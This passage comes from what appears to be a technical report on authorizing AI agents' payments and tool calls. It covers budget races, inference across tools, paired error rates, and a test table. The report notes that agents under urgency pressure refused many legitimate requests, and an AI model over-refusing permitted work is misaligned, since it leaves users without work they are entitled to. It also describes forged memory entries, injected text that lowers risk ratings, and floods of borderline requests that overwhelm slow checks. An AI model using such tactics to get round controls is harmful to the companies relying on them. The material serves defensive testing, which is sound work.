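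The spending total must stay correct when several agents act at once. In an example from Peng and Wu, a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each check the budget, correctly see room for one more credit, and make a transfer, which brings the total to 11. In a larger test with 256 competing operations, the policy engine Cedar received the amount already spent as part of each request. It let through an average of 81 operations, while every design that tied the check to the payment let through exactly 50. One of those designs was an ordinary database transaction written by hand, so a company with one payment database needs no special system for this. Peng and Wu object that this approach puts the policy in program code, where it is harder to review and change.

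Totals don't work for information, because an agent can combine what two tools return and infer something that neither disclosed by itself. For example, an agent allowed to read supplier payments and the legal department's calendar might infer that the company is preparing to sue Norwell.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and Jain (2026) tested whether language models notice such combinations. Nine models approved the individual actions almost without exception, about as readily as harmless ones, but objected when they saw the two related executions together. Pandey and Jain conclude that checks on single actions, however good, cannot enforce some policies, so a monitor has to compare executions or accept false alarms.

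Source labels help with combinations that someone has thought to forbid, for example by stopping a summary of salary data from leaving the company even after several rewrites. But nobody can list in advance everything a reader might infer from permitted documents. Surapani and colleagues reviewed ten families of mechanisms, and none covered R4 more than partially.

### Two rates

A test of the procedure has to measure two kinds of error. Cerruti and colleagues use these rates:

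unauthorized-action rate = unauthorized requests carried out ÷ all unauthorized requests

legitimate-action rate = authorized requests carried out ÷ all authorized requests

The test measures the percentage of authorized requests carried out and the percentage of unauthorized requests carried out. A request counts as carried out only if the agent performs exactly the requested action. Both rates are needed, because a program that refuses everything scores 0 percent on both and one that allows everything scores 100 percent on both. Combining them into one accuracy figure can hide a failure to refuse unauthorized requests. If 20 of 1,000 requests are unauthorized, a program that allows all 1,000 is right 98 percent of the time.

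An experiment by Cerruti and colleagues shows that one rate can change without the other. They added messages that stressed urgency and high stakes and argued for a different action, but changed no permissions. In procurement, the unauthorized-action rate barely moved, from 11.3 to 11.4 percent, while the legitimate-action rate fell from 93.2 to 66.8 percent. A company that counted only unauthorized purchases would have missed that drop. In finance, both rates got worse.

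Fei and colleagues judge an authorizer by whether it refuses the attacker's call once the agent has made it, so testers should send wrongful calls straight to the enforcement point. If they only attack the agent, a cautious model may never propose a wrongful payment, and the test would miss a broken check. But testers need to run the whole agent to measure the legitimate-action rate, because the agent can also fail by choosing the wrong invoice or giving up.

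### The tests

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory text | Call and records | No memory, accurate notes, Norwell's forgeries, or a false note that the manager refused | The same verdict and reasons every time |
| Records | Call and memory | Norwell's status, from "approved" to "under review" | Allowed, then refused |
| Matched requests | All fields but one | One digit of the account, one cent of the amount, the invoice, the employee or the agent | Only the approved version passes |
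| Replay | Approved call | The same call twice, then eight copies at once with a new approval | One payment per approval |
| Expiry | Call and approval | One second before the deadline and one second after | Allowed, then refused |
| Revocation | Call | The manager withdraws the approval while the program is running | Payment or refusal, depending on which the database recorded first |
| Crash | Approved call | The program stops after step 6 and restarts | One payment, with the original key |
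| Lost source | Call, and a memory that lists Norwell as approved | Someone disconnects the supplier register, then reconnects it | Refused, then allowed |

The memory test is needed even though the procedure never reads memory, because the deployed system can differ from the design. For example, a developer may have let a model fill in a missing supplier number, or stored an old answer from the register in a place the agent can edit. Testers should record one proposed call and replay it, changing only the memory. Any change in the verdict reveals a fault. The records test is also necessary, because a check that always refuses would pass the memory test.

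Matched requests are most useful at the boundaries. To test the employee's limit, testers can prepare two otherwise valid invoices, one for 10,000.00 euros and one for 10,000.01, each with its own approval. They should also try writing the same payment in different ways, such as "8400" and "8,400.00", which must produce the same fingerprint. Xu, Fan and colleagues built 324 pairs of calls with the same effect and 324 pairs with different effects, covering 27 high-risk tools.

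Crashes and races depend on timing, so one successful run proves little. Xu, Fan and colleagues stopped and restarted their system in 12,000 runs, at twelve points in the process, and repeated the race between revocation and execution 50 times.

The tests also have to run again whenever the policy changes, even if the change only adds permissions. *Agenra* explains that when permissions can run out, an early call may use up an allowance that a later call needs. Suppose the company lets its agent pay courier charges from the same monthly budget as Norwell's invoices. Each courier payment is valid, but together they may leave too little for Norwell by the end of the month. Testing single requests would miss this, so the company should replay whole months of legitimate work.

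### How strict to be

Surapani and colleagues divide actions into three levels of risk. Low-risk reading needs only a narrow credential and a log. Medium-risk operations need a check at the server. A person should again approve high-risk actions: payments, deletions, external messages, permission changes and software releases.

Computing delay is rarely the deciding factor. A check against a fixed table reportedly takes microseconds, and one that considers the task, the delegation and the source of each value takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. An extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference to a payment that has already waited an hour for the manager. But an agent that makes 200 tool calls in a session would spend 20 seconds on checks of that length, which a user would notice.

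People's time costs more. If a manager's review costs 5 euros and a wrongful payment loses 8,400, the reviews save money when they stop more than one wrongful payment per 1,680 reviews. But a company shouldn't rely too heavily on its past error rate, because attackers will send more forgeries once they learn that nobody reviews payments. The register lookup has no such cost per payment. Its main expense is keeping the register accurate, which the purchasing staff have to do anyway.

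Memory is good enough when a false entry would cause only a small, reversible mistake that the user is likely to notice. The accounts agent can rely on it to choose a report's layout, sort drafts, guess which invoice the employee means, or suggest paying on Friday. It can also use memory to look for documents the employee already has permission to read. If the memory is wrong, the employee gets an unhelpful suggestion and corrects it.

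Some actions look harmless but don't belong in this group. Editing a supplier's record moves no money, but a later payment may depend on it. Reading a confidential file becomes dangerous if the agent can also send email. The company should therefore assign the risk level in code, according to the tool, the data and the recipient. If a model assigned it, injected text could cause the model to rate a payment as lower risk. Surapani and colleagues warn that when a system thoroughly checks only doubtful calls, an attacker can flood the slower check with borderline requests until legitimate ones can't get through.

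The levels also need review when a tool changes, as with Hardy's compiler. If an update makes the calendar tool send invitations to everyone listed, adding a meeting to the employee's own calendar also sends an external message, and the recipients may have come from Norwell's email.
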